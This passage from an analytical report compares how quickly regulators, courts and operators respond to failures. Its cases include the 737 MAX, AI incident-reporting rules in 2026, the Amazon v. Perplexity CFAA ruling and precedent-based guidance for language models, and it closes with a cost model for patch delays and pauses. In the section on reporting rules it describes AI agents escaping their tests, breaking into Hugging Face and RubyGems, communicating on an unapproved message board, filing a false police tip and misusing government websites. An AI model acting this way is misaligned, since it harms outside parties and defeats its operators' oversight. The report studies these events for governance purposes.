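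The FAA had little evidence for the lower figure. By December 2018, MCAS had misfired on two flights, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew regained control, but the second crashed the next day. Nobody had told either crew that MCAS existed, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had no good way to estimate how much better. HSToday reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react. The FAA had also not updated its guidance on assessing risk after an accident for more than a decade.

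According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result. The committee called this inexcusable but accepted that the company had no duty to share it.

The FAA was also estimating the risk of a system it did not yet understand well. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the inspector general's finding that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019, about a month after the estimate. Their subsequent report concluded that Boeing's information had been too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still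 reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed. Faster approval might not have prevented the crash, since the report concerned Boeing's safety documents and did not by itself order anything. But like the lender's new policy, the report awaited approval while the old decision stayed in force.

### Grounding the aircraft

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots had access to the FAA's instructions and followed the central one by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. They then had to move the surface back with a hand wheel, but they couldn't turn the wheel at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA's instructions depended on a manual step that crews could not always perform.

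China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports, from the inspector general's findings, that some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25 per cent. By the rough arithmetic above, the December estimate implies a chance of about 0.6 per cent for the same period.

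The engineer's figure was unfinished, and no manager had reviewed it. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* says the FAA delayed the grounding to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden internal recommendations. This is a fair defence of the agency's motives but a weaker one of its policy, because the aircraft kept flying while the FAA looked for proof that it was dangerous. By contrast, OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts makes doubt a reason to pause.

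The FAA published the summary of its review on 18 November 2020, the same day it cleared the 737 MAX to return to service (FAA, 2020). The new version of MCAS compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time they detect a problem. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. In late 2018, Boeing had expected to finish the software within months. It took much longer, partly because regulators examined the rest of the flight-control system after the second crash and found more faults. Without that crash, the first patch would probably have come out sooner and left some of those faults in place.

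The grounding made most of the 751 days harmless to passengers, because the aircraft carried none for 616 of them. All 157 deaths came during the 132 days in which the FAA relied on pilots to contain the fault. The pause was expensive. Southwest alone had 34 aircraft out of service, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. But with the aircraft on the ground, the FAA could take the time to be thorough without risking passengers' lives.

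Reviewers have repeatedly found problems with how the FAA estimates risk. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* covers a National Academy of Sciences study that made 13 recommendations and criticised the training and expertise of the staff who use the FAA's method. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a later dispute over a feature of the MAX's engines that can let smoke into the cockpit. Accident investigators said the FAA had again relied too heavily on human judgement in assessing that hazard.

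### A threshold of 50 casualties

The FAA knew about the Lion Air crash within hours. When AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, US officials depended on the companies to tell them, and the companies mostly had no legal duty to do so.

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). These are events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to covering them, because OpenAI's agents had been using a message board that their operators had not approved. However, the article concludes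 that OpenAI probably did not have to disclose anything.

A high threshold spares companies and regulators many trivial reports, but it also means that regulators learn little until something terrible has happened. If aviation used the same standard, airlines would have to report crashes but not a flight whose crew struggled with MCAS and landed safely, as the first Lion Air crew did.

California's legislature had passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required wider incident reporting, annual audits and a means of shutting a model down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the state later enacted the narrower SB 53. The MIT Technology Review article attributes the current state of the law to intense industry lobbying. Congress had also begun to consider reporting requirements. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill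 on models' dangerous capabilities that reached the House on 25 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The federal demand of 9 October

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 9 October, 80 days later, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies had to report such incidents and repair the damage. President Trump had created the Force, a task force on advanced AI, only at the end of September. Its leaders acted on the day Anthropic told them that its own models had misused government websites. The misuse included 20 applications for US visas, none of which went through.

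Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the whole statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act swiftly to remedy the harm, and that the process "is not optional". However, the statement doesn't define an incident or mention any statute, penalty or means of enforcement. It refers to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading AI companies, but *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes that agreement as a set of voluntary standards.

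The demand is therefore better described as a strong official warning than as a regulation. Companies that sell to the government or need its goodwill have reasons to comply, and an agency could try to punish a company under some other law. But a company that refused to report would not obviously have broken any rule the Force had made. The demand took eighty days, or one day counting from Anthropic's call, compared with four years for an ordinary rule, because the Force skipped the steps that turn a demand into law.

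It has not started on those steps. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which opened a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to report through.

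The next day, three federal agencies published a usable definition in voluntary guidance. One of them was CISA, which sets the patching deadlines for federal agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance, which defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. In late May, OpenAI saw agents getting online without permission, which would probably have qualified.

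The definition fits Anthropic's false police tip less well, because the agent was arguably following its instructions. A developer could read it narrowly and leave out exactly the cases where an agent's rules permitted something their writers would have rejected.

Faster disclosure would also have made little difference in that case, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. A duty to report immediately applies only once a company knows what its agent has done, so a company that searches its records slowly can still comply. Requiring companies to keep records and review them regularly would do more to speed up detection, and the agencies do ask for tamper-resistant logs in their guidance.

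On 12 November, members of the Force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, because fear of punishment discourages companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround from the previous month's warnings and describes the relief as an incentive for AI companies. Another edition of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a different account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, in which the relief is for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. That version would help Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

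A memo dated 7 December put the advice into effect. It asks agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to share information about incidents they are not legally required to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The administration had returned to asking for voluntary reports two months after the Force called reporting compulsory.

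### Whether European rules reach an agent in a test

The European Commission says the European Union needs no new law on advanced AI models because it already has the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it has "everything in place". In the Commission's view, a company that provides an advanced model must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of the model's main training run until its retirement. That would cover a test agent as well as a released product. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a company to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

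Legal experts are less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The power to recall a model may not help when the model has never left the company's own computers, as with the prototype behind most of OpenAI's incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can say it has shut one model down and is now using another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the company has solved the problem. Anthropic did this voluntarily in October.

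Europe has also had trouble with duties it considers clear. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its agents escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a code-sharing service. If the Commission is right about that duty, the Act already covered the incident and a new rule would not have helped. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argues that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, staff and technical expertise.

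### Acting late or acting on one case

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that the summer's incidents show the law is not ready, because only the worst and most immediately harmful events qualify for reporting. While legislators wait, state officials are using consumer-protection laws to demand information from OpenAI. Those laws were written for companies that cheat their customers, so they are poorly suited to investigating a company that has lost control of its software.

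Rules passed quickly have critics too. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed within weeks of the accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom. She argued that research available at the time suggested several of the act's main requirements would not work. After a scandal, legislators want to be seen to act, and they tend to adopt whatever proposals are already available. Romano has recommended that laws passed in a crisis expire unless legislators renew them.

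The October demand has some of this weakness. The Force wrote it in response to a company that had reported late, so it concentrated on prompt disclosure and threatened companies that delay. Hoefer explains that a candid report sets out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and that a prosecutor or plaintiff could use all of it against the company. Companies under threat may therefore report the bare minimum. The Force seems to have recognised this problem, since it changed its approach within five weeks.

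But a rule that isn't based on an incident can fit just as badly. State legislators had catastrophes in mind when they wrote their laws, and the first serious cases were break-ins that hurt no one. The 737 MAX case partly supports both sides. The FAA took nine days to write its directive, which it based on what had gone wrong on one flight, and the instructions failed a crew in slightly different circumstances. But waiting for a better directive while the aircraft kept flying would have been no safer. Grounding the aircraft worked because it did not depend on a correct understanding of the fault.

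A reporting duty is probably the least risky rule to impose early for AI incidents, because a badly drafted one creates needless paperwork but does not push an agent into doing something dangerous. It can also supply the evidence that later, stricter rules need, especially if it covers near misses. The liability relief is harder to judge because it may bring in reports that companies would otherwise hide, but it may also let a careless company escape the consequences. The Force recommended the relief for 12 months and possibly longer, so agencies have a date by which to review the reports.

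## Courts: how long case law takes to settle a new question

Courts can apply an existing law to a new technology without waiting for a new rule, so they avoid some of the regulatory lag. But they can't act until somebody has suffered harm and sued. A judge then rules on the facts of that dispute, and the loser may appeal. An appeals court's reading of the law binds the lower courts in its region, and later judges extend it to disputes they consider similar. An earlier ruling that guides a later one is a precedent, and the accumulated rulings are case law.

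*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge decides a new question. Precedent limits how far she can depart from past decisions. If several answers fit those decisions equally well, she chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy, then gives her reasons, which later judges can use. Courts therefore fill a gap in the law one dispute at a time, and the delay depends partly on when a suitable dispute arises.

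### Fifteen months for one wrong answer

On 11 November 2022, after a death in the family, a Canadian named Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

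In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still received no refund and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. On 14 February 2024 it ruled that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

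The tribunal's decision came 460 days after the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The ordinary law on careless misstatements was broad enough to cover the case, so the tribunal did not need a law about chatbots. But its order compensated one customer and did not require Air Canada to correct the chatbot, which the airline could have done within days of the complaint. The decision also does not bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal, although lawyers often cite it.

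### Thirty-five years to define unauthorised access

A harder question can take decades to settle. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It was unclear whether employees who were allowed to open a database broke this law when they opened it for a forbidden purpose.

Appeals courts disagreed. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who looked people up in the agency's records for personal reasons. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that breaking an employer's rules on using data was not a crime under the act. For the next nine years, the same search could be a federal computer crime in Georgia but not in California.

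The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money in 2015 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the act. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they open a permitted record with a bad motive.

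The Supreme Court hears few cases and often waits until several appeals courts have disagreed. By 2021 the justices could compare arguments that other judges had applied in real cases, but people had already gone to prison under the reading the Court rejected. The Court also left open whether a website's written terms can close off part of a computer, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

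The leading precedent for companies that act on a user's behalf was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), it established that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. A company that continues after a written demand to stop is acting without authorisation. Nobody had yet asked a court to apply this ruling to an AI agent.

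### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* reports that in November 2024 Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop deploying shopping agents. Amazon said in its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round it. Amazon's lawyer sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon filed the suit four days later under the CFAA and a similar California law.

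| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025: complaint | 9 March 2026: a trial judge orders Perplexity to stop | 125 days |
| 9 March: the order | 17 March: the order is on hold | 8 days |
| 17 March: the hold | 4 August: the Ninth Circuit's ruling | 140 days |
| 4 August: the ruling | 10 September: the court rejects Amazon's further request | 37 days |
| 10 September: the rejection | 21 September: Amazon's amended complaint | 11 days |

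The trial judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. At the appeal hearing in June, the judges were sceptical of Perplexity but struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). One judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of using a decades-old law to block an AI tool (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

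In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is only a tool. Following *Van Buren*, the court took access to mean entering a computer system. It concluded that the customer was the one who entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

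This conclusion depended on the route the data took. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. The customer's computer then carries out those instructions on Amazon's website, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. In the 2016 case, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the judges considered that difference decisive. But a developer could move the browser from the customer's computer to its own servers, and the customer would notice little change. The developer might then be the one accessing the website.

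Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling covers only the two computer-crime laws and leaves other claims open, including those about a website's terms of service. The judges were also predicting who would win based on the evidence so far, and they said that a more autonomous agent could change the result.

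The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief making the same argument about access, welcomed the decision. A software trade association said it "creates profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for what their agents do (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). Amazon feared that the ruling would "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). That fear is reasonable, since the first ruling on a question has unusual influence even when it rests on incomplete evidence.

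MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then amended its complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the new version relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon proves that Perplexity misdescribed how the assistant works, the ruling may lose part of its factual basis.

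LinkedIn had taken a similar path. It failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that a company called hiQ had probably broken the CFAA by collecting public profiles, but in 2022, more than five years after the case began, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, from its store without waiting for a judge, on the evening before it filed the amended complaint.

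The August ruling exposes another gap. When a customer tells an agent to buy toilet paper, somebody has intentionally accessed the shop's computers. But no person decided to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) reports a general view that such break-ins probably don't violate the CFAA, because it requires intent. If an agent is only a tool and nobody meant it to enter, the CFAA may not apply to anyone. A victim might still sue under another law, and a court would then have to start on that question.

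### The interim injunction as a stopgap

The order of 9 March was an interim injunction, which requires someone to do or stop doing something until the court decides the case. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in 2008, the person asking for one must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it.

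Amazon also failed to show irreparable harm. It argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price or product, which the Ninth Circuit considered weak and abstract evidence. The judges also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

Having to show probable success makes an injunction different from a pause under OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, where doubt favours stopping. A judge generally needs a reason to think the applicant is right, which is hardest to show when the legal question is new. (The Ninth Circuit accepts serious questions in place of probable success if the hardship falls much more heavily on the applicant.)

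This protects people from losing their business because of a bad legal theory. If the March order had been in force until August, Perplexity would have lost a feature for 140 days because of a reading of the law that the appeals court considered probably wrong. But injunctions are slow to get. Amazon needed 125 days to get one, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended it before it took effect. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. An order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it.

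### Harm that nobody takes to court

Congress passed the CFAA before the web existed, yet the Ninth Circuit used it to decide a question about AI shopping agents without any amendment. The tribunal in Moffatt likewise applied an old principle to a chatbot. This flexibility is the main advantage of case law over a detailed rule, which can cover only what its drafters thought of.

However, courts rule only on gaps that somebody thinks are worth suing over. A customer who receives $906 from the imaginary retailer for a broken cable has no reason to complain, and few of the lender's applicants would hire a lawyer over the little time they lost to an unnecessary identity check. Neither gap is likely to reach a judge, however many people it affects. Rulings also generally apply to what the parties have already done, so a company may learn the rule only after breaking it.

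### Decided cases as guidance for an agent

Some researchers want to give AI systems the flexibility of precedent without waiting for lawsuits. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models build a collection of decided cases to guide AI behaviour. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" to develop such case law. An operator could also use a decided case as a quick patch. The retailer might record "laptop and cable, cable broken, refund $6" while a manager rewrites the refund line.

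*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the approach on content moderation for three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings for two groups of people. For each new comment or post, software found the 15 most similar past ones. A person or a language model marked which were true precedents, and their outcomes determined the decision. Chen and Zhang compared these decisions with ones based on written guidelines, counting a decision as accurate if it matched the group's own.

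Precedents did significantly better than guidelines in four of the five groups, raising accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models. In these four groups, participants who read the same past cases but could decide freely did no better than those using guidelines, so the gain came from making the precedents binding. The method measures agreement with past decisions, which is useful only if those decisions were good.

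In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 65 borderline requests, such as refund and warranty claims. Each request came with a written policy and three nearly identical past cases. In one comparison, they changed only the past cases' recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve". In another, they left out the outcomes and replaced cases that deserved denial with cases that deserved approval. The table shows the change in the approval rate in percentage points.

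| Model | Outcomes changed to "approve" | Facts changed to favour approval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

The changes in the middle column for Terra, Sol and Opus are too small to distinguish from chance. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence reduced the effect of the outcomes from 39 points to 22. After a patch, the retailer's records would still contain hundreds of $906 refunds, so an operator whose agent consults past decisions would have to correct those records as well as the rule.

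More surprisingly, stronger past cases made every model less generous (right-hand column). One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. When shown past cases in which guests had no water at all, DeepSeek dismissed this as a minor inconvenience. Even correctly recorded cases lowered Opus's agreement with human judges by about 20 points and Sol's by 15, compared with showing no cases. These were borderline requests, chosen because DeepSeek had decided them both ways, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary ones.

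Precedents may help most where a community's standards are largely unwritten, as on Reddit, and least where a capable model can read a clear policy. They also apply less readily to new facts than a court's rulings do. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek precedents that were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the precedents' outcomes moved its decisions by only 6 points, which could be chance. Choosing the most similar cases from other requests raised the effect to 25 points. The retailer's recorded case would probably settle the next case of a broken cable, but it might help little with a camera buyer's cracked lens.

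### Reading an agent's rules as a court reads a statute

Judges also use established methods to interpret the text of a law, such as keeping to its literal words or looking to its purpose. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tried these methods on 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude. They asked five language models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

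To measure disagreement, they used entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of judges giving each answer. If all five agree, *D* is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97.

He et al. tested two remedies, each on the five rules that caused the most disagreement in its own setting. The first told all the models to interpret a rule by the same method. This generally reduced disagreement, though the best method varied from rule to rule. The second had a model redraft the rule until twelve different ways of reading it gave similar answers. On 5,000 new conversations, redrafting cut average entropy, a measure of disagreement, from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

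An operator could run this kind of test on a draft patch and find ambiguous phrases before release instead of after they harm a customer. But redrafting can also change what a rule requires. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it, so a model that stayed silent would now comply. Most people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what the rule's authors intended, so someone who knows their intent still has to approve the new wording.

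## What the cases share, and how much delay is tolerable at high action rates

US courts took 35 years to settle what counts as unauthorised access to a computer, and Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program. In the table, detection time runs from the first harmful action to discovery, and the times in the next two columns start at discovery.

| Case | Detection time | Time to stopgap | Time to full patch | Known exposure | Paused? |
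|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | About 3 days | Hours | About 2 days | No count; 500 million weekly users | No |
| Grok's image edits, 2025–26 | 4 to 5 days from the new button | 11 days | 17 days, disputed | About 3 million sexualised images | No |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Days at most | 40 days | 55 days (containment) | 17,613 recovered actions | For 2 days, then restarted |
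| Anthropic's false police tip, 2026 | At least 62 days | At most 3 weeks | None announced | One tip and an unpublished number of similar actions | Yes, after discovery |
| Lender's identity checks | None, since staff made the change | No stopgap | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |
| CrowdStrike's faulty file, 2024 | Part of 78 minutes | The rest of the 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99 per cent of machines | 8.5 million computers | File withdrawn |
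| Knight Capital's router, 2012 | Minutes at most | None that worked | About 45 minutes (shutdown) | Over 4 million trades | Only at the end |
| Meta's rule on faked video | Under a month for critics, about 3 years for Meta | Fact-checkers' labels, already in use | 13 to 17 months | Unknown | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–20 | About 1 day | 9 days | 751 days | A second crash, with 157 deaths | After 135 days |
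| US law on computer access | Not comparable | None | 35 years | Convictions under a reading later rejected | No |

Writing the new rule seldom took most of the time. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's prompt in an evening, and the lender had its new policy ready before the error began. The long delays came when people had to work out what a warning meant, agree on a definition, or find someone with the authority to decide. A tool that only drafts patches faster would not shorten most of these delays.

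The stopgaps that worked best could be used without a correct diagnosis. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and CrowdStrike withdrew its file before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong. Knight's engineers tried to repair the fault instead and spread it.

In most of the cases there was also an earlier warning, such as testers' impression that the new ChatGPT was slightly off. But these cases are well known because the warnings came true. They don't show that every warning deserves a pause, because false alarms rarely get a published chronology. Whether a warning deserves one depends on the downsides of pausing and how fast the harm is growing.

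### How long a harm budget lasts

The aim of governing agents, as Kaptein and colleagues describe it, is to get as much useful work from them as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within an acceptable bound. An operator can treat that bound as a harm budget, *B*. If a gap causes harm worth *H* an hour, then

*H* = action rate × share of actions that meet the gap × harm per affected action

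tolerable patch delay = *B* / *H* − detection time

The imaginary retailer makes six $900 overpayments an hour, so *H* is $5,400. A budget of $100,000 lasts 18.5 hours. The accounts department needs 48 hours to notice the problem, so the agents have spent the whole budget more than a day before anyone starts on a patch. The tolerable patch delay is therefore negative, and faster drafting, testing or approval cannot make it positive.

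The 100 human clerks who follow the same faulty instruction lose only $90 an hour in total, so the same budget lasts about 46 days. If detection took two days, the retailer would have 44 days left for the patch. That is enough even if the patch takes 43 days, the median for fixing software flaws that attackers already use. Procedures that were fast enough for clerks can therefore be far too slow for agents.

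### Review time and the risk of a bad patch

The budget sets a deadline for the patch, but it doesn't determine how much of the available time to spend checking it. A hurried patch can do more damage than the gap it is meant to close. An illustrative model, in which all the numbers are assumptions, can show how the two risks trade off.

Let *q* be the chance that an unreviewed patch is bad, and *C* the cost if a bad patch goes live. Suppose that *T* hours of review reduce the chance to *q*·exp(−*T*/*τ*), where *τ* (tau) is larger when review works more slowly. The expected cost is then

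cost = *H*·*T* + *C*·*q*·exp(−*T*/*τ*)

One more hour of review costs *H*, because the gap stays open, and it saves about (*qC*/*τ*)·exp(−*T*/*τ*). The operator should stop reviewing when the two are equal, which gives

best review time = *τ*·ln(*qC* / (*τH*))

or zero if that is negative. Let *q* be 0.2, *C* be $1 million and *τ* be 12 hours, so that the chance of a bad patch halves about every 8.3 hours.

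| Harm from the gap per hour | Best review time | Chance that the patch is still bad | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 40 hours | 0.7% | $31,000 |
| $6,000 | 12 hours | 7% | $146,000 |
| $60,000 | None | 20% | $200,000 |

Review saves the most at the start, about $16,700 an hour, so delaying a patch for review is never worthwhile if the open gap costs more than that per hour. In the bottom row, the operator's best choice is to release the patch without any review and accept a one-in-five chance of a million-dollar mistake.

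Suppose that pausing the agent stops the harm but costs $2,000 an hour in lost business. Each hour of review then costs the operator $2,000 instead of *H*, so pausing is cheaper whenever *H* is higher than $2,000. The operator can review the patch for about 25 hours, after which the chance of a bad patch is 2.4 per cent and the expected cost is $75,000, however harmful the gap was. That is about half the cost in the middle row and well under half the cost in the bottom row. In the top row, pausing would more than double the cost, so the operator should let the agent run.

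The results depend heavily on *q*. Customers reversed fewer than one in a thousand of the automatic software updates that Qualys counted. If *q* were 0.001, review would stop being worthwhile once the gap cost more than $83 an hour. But the software's makers had already tested those updates, unlike a rule that a manager rewrote in two hours. An operator could estimate its own *q* from the share of past patches it had to withdraw.

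A staged rollout mainly reduces *C*. If a bad patch reaches only 1 per cent of agents before somebody notices, it might cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, and a long review beforehand makes little sense. But the other 99 per cent keep using the old rule, so most of the gap stays open for a while.

### What the model leaves out

People rarely know *H* when they discover a gap, but the model still works with some of this uncertainty because the expected cost depends only on the average of the possible values. If a gap probably costs $600 an hour but might cost $60,000, a 1 in 42 chance of the higher figure raises the average to $2,000, the point at which pausing starts to pay. An operator who can't rule out the bad case with some confidence should therefore pause first and estimate afterwards, the opposite of what OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June 2026.

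*H* can also grow, for example when customers share a trick. If it doubles every 12 hours, the best review time without a pause falls by about 41 per cent, from 40 hours to 24 in the first row and from 12 to 7 in the second.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the model, which adds up losses in dollars as if they could all be made good later. That is roughly true of refunds but false of plane crashes. A stolen password falls in between, because the harm depends on what the thief does with it. For actions that nobody can undo, a separate limit is safer than a price. Under that limit, the agent blocks the action by default and a person decides whether to allow it, regardless of the formula's result.

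The model also covers only the time after someone has found the gap, so it is of little use in a case like Anthropic's false police tip, where most of the delay was in detection.

### Stop conditions approved in advance

If people approve an agent's stop conditions in advance, as stock exchanges do with trading halts, the approval adds nothing to the patch delay. A stop condition can take effect before anyone has discovered the gap, which is the only way the retailer could stay within its $100,000.

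The model also gives a rule for doubtful alarms. If an alarm has a chance *p* of being genuine, pausing is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than the hourly cost of the pause. If a pause costs $2,000 an hour, that chance must be above one in three when the gap would cost $6,000 an hour, but only above one in 30 when it would cost $60,000.

That second figure is also the best argument against relying on such alarms. An alarm that is wrong 29 times out of 30 may be worthwhile in theory, but the staff who restart the agent each time will soon want to raise the threshold or switch the alarm off. Somebody also has to find a number that tracks the harm, and the retailer's total refunds would not track a steady six overpayments an hour.

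Stopping an agent must not require a new approval, either. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect. Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before the leaders of its response understood what the agents had been doing.

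### Slower agents and narrower permissions

Halving an agent's action rate halves *H*, which doubles how long the harm budget lasts. It affects the best review time less, adding about 8.3 hours with each halving in the example. But the agent also does half as much useful work.

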